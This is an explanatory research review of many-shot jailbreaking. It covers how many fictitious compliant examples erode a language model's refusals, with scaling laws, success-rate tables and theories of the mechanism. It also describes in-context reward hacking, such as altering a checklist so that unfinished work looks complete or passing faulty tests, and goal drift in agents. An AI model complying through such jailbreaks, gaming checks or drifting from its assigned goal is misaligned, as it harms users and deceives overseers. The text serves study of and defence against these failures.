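# Which sense of in-context learning explains many-shot jailbreaking and related safety failures

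## Two meanings of in-context learning and three safety failures

A large language model is a program that predicts text by splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, giving a probability to every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the text in the prompt still changes what the model predicts. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lets one model translate, classify or do sums with only a suitable prompt. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that growth also opened a new class of vulnerabilities.

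"In-context learning" has two established meanings, and an explanation of a safety failure may hold for one but not the other. The term can mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, or that it learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) treat these as a macro and a micro view of much the same ability and expect them to correlate on average. Some writers use the term more loosely, as in *Nested Learning* (2025), which applies it to any adaptation to a given context.

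### Token-loss difference

A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Write L(t) for the average loss on the token at position t, over many texts:

L(t) = average of −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

In a made-up example, a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a token-loss difference of 0.4. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rises from about 5% to about 7.4%, or by a factor of about 1.5. Ordinary features of a text can produce this gain. By token 500 of a news report, for example, the names, place and writing style have all appeared, and many of them will appear again.

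This usage goes back to an appendix of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against position in a 1,024-token context. Loss fell as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They left open whether the cause was correlations in language itself or the model's architecture and training. Olsson and colleagues reduced the curve to a single score, the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, so a more negative score was better. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily". Token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context, and by token 50 a model can already tell the language and the type of document. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reversed the sign and proposed the name token-loss difference, because the older name, "ICL score", could be confused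 with the other meaning of in-context learning.

### Few-shot task performance

The second meaning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model a number of solved examples followed by one unsolved case, with no change to its weights. A harmless prompt of this kind might read:

```
hot → cold
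tall → short
early → late
empty →
```

Each solved line is a shot, and the last line is the query. The model answers correctly if it continues with "full." Few-shot task performance is the share of new queries the model completes correctly. Yin and Steinhardt measured it with ten shots per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. Brown and colleagues used as many shots as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100, and compared the results with those for one shot and no shots. On multiple-choice tasks, they counted the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, usually averaging the likelihood per token to avoid penalizing longer options. On free-form tasks, they compared the model's text with a reference answer.

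This is now the more common usage. *When Context Sticks* (2026), for instance, defines in-context learning as learning tasks from a few demonstrations.

Examples in a prompt can convey the form of the answer as well as the task, as Brown and colleagues found with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The examples let the model infer that the answer was exactly one word long, which a plain prompt leaves unclear. Brown and colleagues guessed that one example did worse than none because models need several to recognise the pattern.

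The two measures can easily diverge. Token-loss difference averages over all kinds of tokens, so a model that only became better at repeating names would improve on it and still fail at giving opposites. A few-shot score counts one answer per prompt, and such answers are a tiny fraction of the text used to measure average loss.

### Attention heads: copying and task representation

Both measures describe a model's behaviour, and the candidate mechanisms behind that behaviour lie in the attention heads of the transformer, the architecture used by nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. An attention head is a component that assigns weights to earlier positions and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current one. Pythia 6.9B, a mid-sized open research model, has 1,024 attention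 heads across 32 layers.

An induction head supports copying by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, attending to the token that followed it, and raising the probability that the model outputs that token next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. One records at each position which token came before it, and the other searches those records for the current token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, and Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences to define and detect such heads. They also conjectured a fuzzy version, in which a head matches things that are similar rather than identical and completes with something similar. This would extend copying well beyond literal repetition.

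A function vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples show. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located these heads by a substitution test:

1. They ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as opposites, and stored each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task and the model usually failed.
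3. They replaced one head's output with its stored average and measured how far the probability of the correct answer rose.

The function vector heads are those with the largest effect, averaged over tasks. Todd and colleagues kept the top ten in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' stored outputs for that task. When Todd and colleagues added the vector to a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task. The vector for finding opposites triggers a procedure that the rest of the network carries out, rather than containing the procedure itself.

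Which heads belong to this class depends somewhat on the test. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text. On one of the paper's tasks, that ranking shared only two of ten heads with the substitution test.

### Why a measure does not reveal a mechanism

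It is tempting to pair the first measure with copying and the second with task representation. Neither pairing follows from the definitions.

Part of the fall in loss comes from the statistics of the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the conditional entropy of the next token, which is the uncertainty an ideal predictor would still have after seeing the preceding n tokens. More context cannot raise that uncertainty, and the paper hypothesizes that it declines as a power law in n. Any model close to the ideal predictor will show this decline, whatever its internal workings. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues argue that loss must fall with context in any model trained to predict such sequences. The shape of the curve depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative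 Modeling* (2020) found a power-law trend with position for language and video but none for images, where loss was highest at the first pixels and near the centre.

Few-shot scores are just as ambiguous. If "empty → full" had already appeared in the list of opposites, the model could get the answer by copying alone. If only "full → empty" had appeared, it might use a fuzzy match or a function vector. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance dropped only marginally, so a good score on those tasks did not even show that the model had used the pairing of inputs with labels.

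Evidence about mechanism therefore has to come from intervention, mainly ablation, in which researchers disable an attention head, often by fixing its output at its average, and see what gets worse. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function vector heads, whereas token-loss difference depends more on induction heads in all but the smallest models.

### A third possibility: examples select a behaviour

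Copying and task representation explain how information travels from the examples to the answer, but not where the model's ability to do the task comes from. Brown and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether a model learns a task afresh from its prompt or recognises one from training. Min and colleagues favour the view that the examples serve for "task location", while the ability itself comes from pretraining, the first phase of training on general text. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion theoretically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They modelled a learner that first fits the pretraining data and then, with its weights frozen, receives task examples as input. They concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

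Applied to safety, this idea implies that a model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps the ability to comply with them, and that a long run of examples makes compliance the more likely continuation of the text. This account only partly competes with task representation, since a function vector also triggers something the model can already do. The two accounts differ on tasks that pretraining never covered. If examples only select abilities the model already has, they should fail on those tasks, an implication that Min and colleagues draw themselves.

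### The three failures

A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Many-shot jailbreaking places many fictitious examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a new request, so that the model follows the pattern even though it never gave those answers itself. Earlier researchers had studied the attack with a few examples, and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) extended it to hundreds. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

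Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. It is mostly a problem of training, where rewards change the weights. In-context reward hacking occurs without any change to the weights, when a model uses feedback it receives during use to improve the stated objective and causes unwanted side effects. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), a model attempts a task, receives its score, writes a reflection on how to do better and tries again, with all earlier attempts still in its context. One task rewards the model for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appears complete. The failure can also occur without tampering. *COBALT* (2026) studies coding models that can revise their programs but cannot alter the tests that provide their feedback. Those tests are sometimes wrong,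 so revising a program to pass them can move it away from what the user wanted.

In an in-context goal shift, a model departs from its assigned goal as its context fills with material that points towards a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and study it in agents, models that act over many steps using software tools. Their agent manages a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as minimising emissions, while it receives news items and emails that contain arguments for profit but no instruction to change course. They score drift by how much this pressure reduces the portion of its budget that the agent puts into shares that fit its goal. The material can also be a record of actions by a weaker agent that had already drifted, as in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026).

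Many-shot jailbreaking is the only one of the three failures built from examples in Brown and colleagues' sense. Agents accumulate a history of attempts, scores and past decisions, and it is disputed whether this history affects a model the way a set of examples does.

### Where many-shot jailbreaking falls between the two meanings

The set-up of many-shot jailbreaking is plainly few-shot learning: solved examples, then a query. Its main measure looks more like token loss. Besides success rates, Anil and colleagues track the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a compliant answer:

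NLL = average of −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

The q's and a's are the n example requests and answers, q* is the new request, and a* is a particular harmful answer to it. This is the same logarithmic loss as before, but computed only on the tokens of a* and plotted against the number of shots instead of the position in a text. Anil and colleagues note that it is related to earlier work on loss at different token positions.

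NLL can show change while successes are still too rare to count. In a hypothetical case, if an answer's NLL falls from 12 to 8, the answer becomes about 55 times more likely, but its probability is still only about 1 in 3,000. Anil and colleagues found that NLL falls with the number of shots according to a power law. Its intercept is the starting difficulty, and its slope is the rate at which further shots reduce that difficulty.

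The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a compliant answer cannot show which mechanism is responsible, because at least three would lower it. Copying would make the answer's stock phrases more likely. The model could also be representing the task as "answer whatever the user asks", or selecting a compliant way of responding that it learned in pretraining. Anthropic's description of many-shot jailbreaking as "a special case of in-context learning" fits all three.

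### What each account predicts

Experiments can distinguish the accounts where their predictions differ. The predictions in the table are inferred from the mechanisms, assuming in each case that the account is the main cause. If copying is fuzzy, the predictions in the copying column would be weaker, especially the one about topic. The selection account is about where a behaviour comes from and implies nothing definite about attention heads.

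The last row matters most in practice. Anil and colleagues warn that if the circuits behind many-shot jailbreaking also serve in-context learning in general, it may be hard to block the jailbreak without harming that learning. This problem applies most directly if the jailbreak works through copying or task representation, because a defence would have to interfere with mechanisms that ordinary prompts use. If it works through selection, developers could work on the unwanted behaviour itself.

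| Change or test | Copying by induction heads | Task representation by function vector heads | Selection of an existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and request differ in topic | Large loss of effect; only shared stock phrases carry over | Small loss if the examples show a general task, large if they show a narrow one | Small loss if the behaviour is general across topics |
| More diverse examples | Help mainly by raising the chance of a close match | Help, because they imply a broader task | Help, because they rule out narrower behaviours |
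| Different presentation, such as new speaker labels | Little effect if consistent within the prompt | Little effect once several examples have shown the task | Changes the starting point, since familiar formats cue trained behaviour |
| Larger model | Modest change, since small models already copy | Stronger effect | Fewer examples needed if the model distinguishes behaviours better |
| Induction heads disabled | Large drop | Little change | No firm prediction |
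| Function vector heads disabled | Little change | Large drop | A drop only if these heads carry the cue |
| Mitigation that should work | Breaking up repeated patterns in the prompt, or damping induction heads | Detecting or suppressing the representation of the harmful task | Training that weakens the unwanted behaviour, or strong cues for the intended one |

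## How harmful behaviour scales with the number of examples

The main scaling measurements of many-shot jailbreaking come from Anil and colleagues, who tested five models from 2023. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and some, for comparison, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), and Mistral 7B, a small open model. Newer models have replaced all five, so the success rates are out of date. The shape of the curves still matters because Anil and colleagues take it as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning work in similar ways.

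### Success rates on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues prepared three sets of questions. The first contained about 10,000 requests, in four categories, that break AI providers' usage policies. The second contained yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, with examples in which the assistant gives the malign answer. The third contained 568 harmless questions, with examples in which the assistant insults the user.

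Claude 2.0 classified each answer to the policy-breaking requests as harmful or not, and was right on 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases. The table gives the success rates of attacks against Claude 2.0.

| Shots | Deception | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination | Violent or hateful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 0.39% | 1.95% | 0.00% |
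| 32 | 18.36% | 11.72% | 8.20% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 31.25% | 33.20% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 39.84% | 64.45% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 57.42% | 67.58% | 39.06% |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.39% is one harmful answer in 256, and the differences among the lowest rates are probably noise. Beyond those, the rates clearly rise with the number of examples. In the deception category, the rate went from 0.39% at one shot to 5.86% at 16 and 72.66% at 205. The rates showed no plateau even with the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

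Some behaviours took far fewer shots than others. After about eight shots, Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time but almost never complied with policy-breaking requests. After about 128 shots, all five models gave the malign answer to the psychopathy questions nearly every time. A separate group within the project repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, and reached conclusions consistent with the project's other findings.

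### What NLL adds to a success rate

Anil and colleagues fitted their scaling law to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, which can reveal changes too small to show up in success rates. They didn't need to sample answers, because they gave the model a text that already included the harmful ones and read off the probability of each token. One pass over a text with 100 question-answer pairs gives measurements for 100 answers, each with a different number of examples before it. The method requires access to token probabilities, so the comparison excludes Google's models.

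NLL and the success rate can diverge because any harmful answer counts as a success, whereas NLL measures the probability of one particular wording. A model certain to comply with a request for a paragraph would still spread its probability over a huge number of possible paragraphs, so the NLL of any one of them would stay well above zero. A yes-or-no question leaves little room for different wordings, so NLL converts almost directly into a success rate. For example, an NLL of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%.

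For longer answers, the conversion has to be measured experimentally. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) averaged NLL over the tokens of each answer. They estimated that on one of their datasets, harmful answers begin to appear when this average is around 1.0, a typical probability of 37% per token.

### The power law

The law that Anil and colleagues fitted is:

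expected NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots. "Expected" means averaged over many requests and many choices of examples.
- C is the intercept. If K is zero, it equals the NLL after one shot.
- α is the slope. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), however many shots the prompt already has.
- K is a floor that NLL approaches but never passes, however long the prompt.

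If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α · log n, a straight line on logarithmic axes. A positive K makes the line bend and level off.

C and α affect NLL differently. For example, with the invented constants C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, NLL is 10 divided by the square root of n. It reaches 1 at 100 shots, where the answer has a probability of 37%. In general, when K = 0, NLL reaches 1 at n = C^(1/α).

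| Constants (K = 0) | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 10 shots | NLL at 100 shots | Shots until NLL reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, α = 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 100 |
| C doubled to 20 | 20 | 6.3 | 2 | 400 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 10,000 |

Doubling C multiplies the required number of shots by four, while halving α squares it. This is why Anil and colleagues judge a defence mainly by whether it changes the slope. A floor would be an even better defence, since with K = 2 the NLL would never fall to 1.

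The same constants explain why the attack can seem to start working suddenly. NLL declines smoothly, but the probability of the answer is e^(−NLL). In the first row, that probability is 0.005% at one shot, 0.7% at four, 8% at 16 and 29% at 64. The deception column in the table of success rates rises in much the same way. A sudden rise in successes is therefore not evidence that a new mechanism takes over at some number of shots.

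The law fitted every task in the study, and the lines became straight once there were enough shots. The four categories of policy-breaking request differed greatly in content but had similar slopes, which suggests the rate of decline does not depend much on a request's subject.

The law fits less well for short prompts. At zero shots, the formula gives an infinite NLL, which is impossible for any answer the model could produce. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a "bounded power law", which replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is roughly the number of shots needed before the NLL starts to fall. It fit the psychopathy results well even for small n, although they concede that this may only be because it has an extra constant.

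### Does a shared curve imply a shared mechanism?

Anil and colleagues hypothesize that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning work through similar mechanisms. To test this, they gave the pretrained base model of Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six harmless datasets, including tests of logic, common sense and trivia. The negative log-likelihood of the target answers again fell as a power law in the number of examples, which they describe as "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related.

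Ordinary text gives the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had found a power law within 1,024 tokens, and *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) extended the finding to versions of Llama 2 built for much longer contexts. Loss followed a power law plus a constant:

loss = A · c^(−β) + γ

This is the same formula as the one for jailbreaking, with the context length c, in tokens, in place of the number of shots. A and β correspond to C and α, and γ is the floor of the loss. In the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context length multiplied the part of the loss above γ by about 0.7, so β was about 0.5.

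Many-shot jailbreaking, few-shot learning and falling token loss all follow the same kind of curve, so the curve alone can't settle which sense of in-context learning is at work. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that few-shot learning and falling token loss depend on largely different attention heads, despite their similar curves. Anil and colleagues also describe two distinct simplified mechanisms that both produce power laws, which weakens any inference from the curve to its cause.

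Power laws can appear even when the model has no examples to learn from. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which a model attempts each mathematical problem many times, and others in which researchers repeatedly try to jailbreak it with the same harmful request. The attempts are independent, so later ones cannot benefit from earlier ones. In both sets of experiments, the negative logarithm of the average success rate still falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

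Averaging over problems of varying difficulty can produce a power law even when no single problem follows one. Suppose each problem has a fixed chance p of success on every attempt. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average chance of failing every time is 1/(k + 1), which is very nearly a power law with an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues also average over many requests, so some of the regularity in their curves could come from differences in difficulty among the requests.

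Other formulas fit the data too. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law from the idea that a model uses the examples to update the probability of each possible task. On GPT-2 models of several sizes, their law was as accurate as existing ones, and it also predicted when examples would bring back a behaviour that training had suppressed. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits success rates with a logistic (S-shaped) curve that uses the number of harmful examples and other variables, and reports accurate predictions for combinations of conditions left out of the fit. This curve is compatible with a power law for NLL because success rate and NLL are different quantities. But if formulas based on different theories all fit, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of those theories.

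The formulas are also hard to tell apart because the data run only from one shot to 205, little more than two factors of ten. Many curves that fall quickly and then slowly look alike over such a range, especially when each formula has three or four adjustable constants. The test by Anil and colleagues was worth running, because a departure from a power law would have counted against their hypothesis. But passing it makes a shared mechanism only slightly more likely, because many other explanations predict the same result. Finding the same slope for harmful and harmless tasks would be stronger evidence than finding the same formula, and an intervention that changed both slopes together would be stronger still.

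### The argument from model size

Model size seems to help distinguish the two senses of in-context learning. Anil and colleagues attacked five models from the Claude 2.0 family, whose sizes are given only as labels from "tiny" to "huge". The larger models had steeper slopes and tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of success.

Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 was about the same whether a model had two layers or 13 billion parameters, once it had passed an early stage of training in which induction heads form. The differences between models also stayed small when the researchers measured from various positions to the last token of an 8,192-token context, and by some of these definitions small models improved slightly more than large ones.

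One could argue from these two results that if many-shot jailbreaking gets stronger with model size and token-loss difference does not, the jailbreak must depend on whatever drives few-shot task performance. This would favour task representation over copying, since even small models can copy, but the argument has three weaknesses.

The most basic distinction between the two results is that token-loss difference measures absolute change in loss, whereas the slope of a power law measures proportional change. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The token-loss difference is 0.4 for both, but on logarithmic axes the average slope is about 0.06 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one. The token-loss difference can therefore stay constant while the slope grows with model size.

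Measurements on ordinary text show the same kind of growth. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, larger models had a larger β, so their loss above the floor fell proportionally faster as the context grew. A steeper slope in larger models is therefore not specific to few-shot learning. The measured difference between large and small models also depends on where the measurement starts. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* likewise describes faster improvement at early tokens in larger models. A score that starts at token 50 misses nearly all of this advantage.

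The third weakness comes from Anil and colleagues' own appendix, where few-shot slopes do not always depend on size. They fitted a double scaling law to a family of models with up to 52 billion parameters:

NLL(n, N) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K(N)

N is the number of parameters, and K(N) is a floor that varies with N. The exponent α is the same for every model size. This law fitted well on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. On those tasks, larger models started out better but did not learn faster from the examples.

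A floor that varies with model size can also make slopes look different when the exponent α is the same. Suppose NLL follows 10 · n^(−0.5) + K, where the floor K is 0 for a large model and 4 for a small one. Between one and 100 shots, NLL falls from 10 to 1 in the large model and from 14 to 5 in the small one. Straight lines through those points on logarithmic axes would have slopes of 0.5 and 0.22, even though α is 0.5 in both models. The estimated slope therefore depends on how the fit treats K, though it is unclear whether this affected the Claude 2.0 comparison.

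The double scaling law does not refute the size trend, because the models in that test belonged to an older line than Claude 2.0 and the law failed on the psychopathy questions, the only harmful dataset for which Anil and colleagues discuss it. Larger models may still learn harmful behaviour from examples faster. Even if they do, that would not show which sense of in-context learning is responsible, because the slope for ordinary token loss can also rise with size.

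### Replications on later models

Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law for negative log-likelihood (NLL) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts with up to 48 examples. They had two other language models judge the answers. On one set of harmful requests, the judges found 5% to 8% of answers inappropriate with no examples, 4% to 7% with four and 44% to 46% with 48. For insults, the rate was 2% with no examples, 42% with four and 96% or 97% with 48. As with Claude 2.0, it took far fewer examples to elicit insults than to elicit inappropriate answers to harmful requests.

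*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four undefended models with 32 to 256 shots. Attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose with the number of shots but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, went from 22.0% to 39.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, so more examples did not always help the attack.

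The figures for the two small models are uncertain because Chen and colleagues' main comparison lists the same 63.5% and 39.5% as results for 32 shots, which conflicts with their account of how the rates change with prompt length. The comparison also gives success rates of about 10% at 32 shots for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results complicate the forecast by Anil and colleagues that larger models would be more vulnerable unless developers found a remedy. DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger than the two small open models and was much harder to jailbreak. But size is only one difference between them, and safety training could easily account for the gap. The 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 also cannot be compared directly with the 72.66% for Claude 2.0, because the requests, the examples and the judge of harmfulness differed. All the models Chen and colleagues tested date from 2024 or 2025, so their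 rates cannot be used to predict those of the newest systems.

The lack of NLL curves for these newer models is a larger gap for understanding the mechanism. A low success rate at 256 shots could reflect a high intercept, a shallow slope or a floor, which have very different consequences as shots are added. With K = 0, for example, the harmful answer would have a probability of about 10% at 256 shots either with C = 37 and α = 0.5 or with C = 5.3 and α = 0.15. NLL would fall to 1 at about 1,400 shots with the first pair of values and at about 67,000 with the second.

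## Mathematical models of learning from many examples

A power law describes how success rises with the number of shots but does not explain why. Researchers can instead build a mathematical model from an assumption about how examples affect a language model, then derive the expected curve. They have applied three such assumptions to many-shot jailbreaking: that an attention head averages the examples, that the examples serve as evidence about which behaviour to adopt, and that they act as a hidden form of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset).

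### An attention head that averages the shots

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a toy model, a deliberately simplified transformer that works in three stages:

1. The early layers gather the information in each shot onto the shot's last token.
2. In a middle layer, one attention head gives equal weight to the last token of every shot and passes the average to the new question.
3. The later layers combine that average with the question and produce the answer. Nothing else in the examples affects it.

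A harmless example is the prompt "banana yellow, grass green, blood red, sky". The attention head averages the information at the three colour words, and the later layers apply the result to "sky".

Write vᵢ for the vector that the head reads from shot i. With n shots, its output is:

hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

If the shots are random draws from a large pool, this average settles towards an expected value v̄, and the variance of its error shrinks as 1/n. The later layers turn the question x and the head's output into a probability of success, f(x + hₙ). A Taylor expansion approximates f near v̄ by its slope and its curvature. In the slope term, errors in opposite directions cancel on average. The curvature term depends on squared errors, which do not cancel, so it leaves a remainder proportional to 1/n:

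expected success rate ≈ f(x + v̄) + c/n

The constant c depends on the curvature of f and on how much the vectors vary from shot to shot. For example, if the limit were 90% and c were −0.1, the expected rate would be 80% at one shot, 89% at ten and 89.9% at 100. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) also approaches its limit at a rate of 1/n, provided the limiting probability is above zero. In terms of the fitted power law, the toy model has a slope of 1 for every task and model size.

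Measured slopes vary. Anil and colleagues found steeper ones in larger models, and the exponent for ordinary token loss in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was about 0.5. The success rates of Claude 2.0 on deception requests also fit a 1/n law poorly over most of their range. If those rates were approaching 100%, a 1/n law would halve the shortfall each time the number of shots doubled. The shortfall was 94% at 16 shots, 82% at 32, 63% at 64 and 49% at 128, so each doubling removed less than a quarter of it. Only the last step fits, with a shortfall of 27% at 205 shots compared with the 30% a 1/n law would give. The derivation holds only for large n, so we would expect this late agreement if the toy model were right, but a single step is very weak evidence for it.

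A more basic difficulty is that averaging over more shots does not change the head's expected output, which is v̄ after one shot and after 200. Extra shots therefore help only by reducing noise. Noise reduction alone could raise the success rate from 0.39% with one shot to 72.66% with 205 only if compliance required a vector so close to v̄ that one shot almost never produced it.

Anil and colleagues mention a second source of a 1/n term that avoids this difficulty. The head also pays some attention to the token that marks the start of the text, and that token's share shrinks as shots are added. If the start token receives as much attention as s shots, its share is s/(n + s). With s = 50, for example, the shots together receive 2% of the attention when there is one of them, 50% when there are 50 and 80% when there are 200, so the signal from the examples does grow. The start token's share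 can also be written as 1/(1 + n/s), which is the "bounded power law" from the previous section with an exponent of 1.

With a strong pull from the start token, the toy model's curve levels off at both ends. This bears on an objection by Arora and colleagues, who argue that the toy model cannot be the real mechanism because its power law levels off only for large n, while curves that level off at both ends fit real language models better. The toy model still does not explain why slopes differ between models.

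The toy model describes few-shot learning in that shots come before a query, but its derivation does not depend on what the vectors represent. The averaging head is a function vector head if vᵢ represents the task, and an induction head if vᵢ represents a token to repeat. Anil and colleagues present the model as a simplification of Todd and colleagues' function vectors and related findings, and treat simple induction, such as continuing the sequence "a a a a", as a special case. Even good evidence for averaging would therefore not show whether a model copies tokens or represents the task. Anil and colleagues did not test for averaging inside a real model.

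### Examples as evidence about behaviour

Arora and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. They assume that a language model has learned a set of tasks, each with a prior probability, and that every example in the prompt shifts probability towards the tasks that best predict it. Many-shot jailbreaking can be described with just two tasks, complying with harmful requests and refusing them. The update takes three steps.

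1. Before any examples, the odds of compliance are the prior probability of complying divided by that of refusing.
2. Let P₊ be the probability of a compliant answer under the complying behaviour and P₋ its probability under the refusing one. Each compliant example multiplies the odds by P₊/P₋.
3. The probability of a compliant answer to the next request is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two behaviours.

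Suppose that the prior probability of complying is 0.001, P₊ is 0.9 and P₋ is 0.01. One example multiplies the odds by 90, from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 11, and a second makes compliance the favourite at 8 to 1. Real models need far more examples than that. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply the number of examples by an efficiency coefficient, E, which they estimate from the data:

odds after n examples = prior odds × (P₊/P₋)^(E·n)

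They justify the coefficient by noting that models read token by token and that some examples are more informative than others. With E = 0.05, twenty examples count as one. The table gives the resulting chance of a compliant answer for the original prior and for one 100 times smaller.

| Shots | Prior 0.001 | Prior 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 80% | 7.7% |
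| 60 | 90% | 79% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% |

The smaller prior shifts the curve about 20 shots to the right and changes nothing else. Cutting the prior by another factor of 100 would shift it another 20 shots. With no examples, the two models comply at almost the same rate, so a safety test made of single requests would hardly distinguish them.

This model fits the idea that examples select an existing behaviour, and it covers both senses of in-context learning. Arora and colleagues state their theorem for the next symbol in a document, treating each earlier symbol as evidence about the document's source. The same formula can therefore describe falling loss in ordinary text or rising accuracy over a list of examples.

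### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

The model implies that safety training could work in two ways. It could lower the prior probability of the harmful behaviour, which delays the jailbreak, or it could damage the language model's knowledge of how to carry the behaviour out, which lowers P₊ and therefore the final level of compliance. Arora and colleagues looked for both effects in small models they trained from scratch.

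The training data came from five artificial sources, which stand in for behaviours. Each source is a random process that emits symbols according to its own hidden rules. Arora and colleagues trained models with one to 16 layers on an equal mixture of the five, then fine-tuned the models on the first source alone, which suppressed the other four. They then gave the models short sequences from a single source as examples, measured the probability the models assigned to the correct final symbol of the next sequence, and fitted their law to the results.

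Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the estimated prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of each source largely intact, and examples from a suppressed source could still bring back that source's behaviour. Beyond a threshold amount of fine-tuning, the estimated prior moved abruptly to the favoured source. The threshold was higher for larger models. Arora and colleagues matched the models by amount of computation because, when they matched by number of training steps, undertrained small models exaggerated the effect of size.

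Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It lowered the models' probabilities for symbols from all five sources, including the favoured one, and every formula fitted worse as training went on. So safety training is not always a simple change of prior, even in an artificial setting.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions, using three personality tests and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. The instruction-trained version had a lower estimated prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated probability of those behaviours still rose until it levelled off. They conclude that the training reduced the prior but did not change the model's ability to learn the behaviours from examples.

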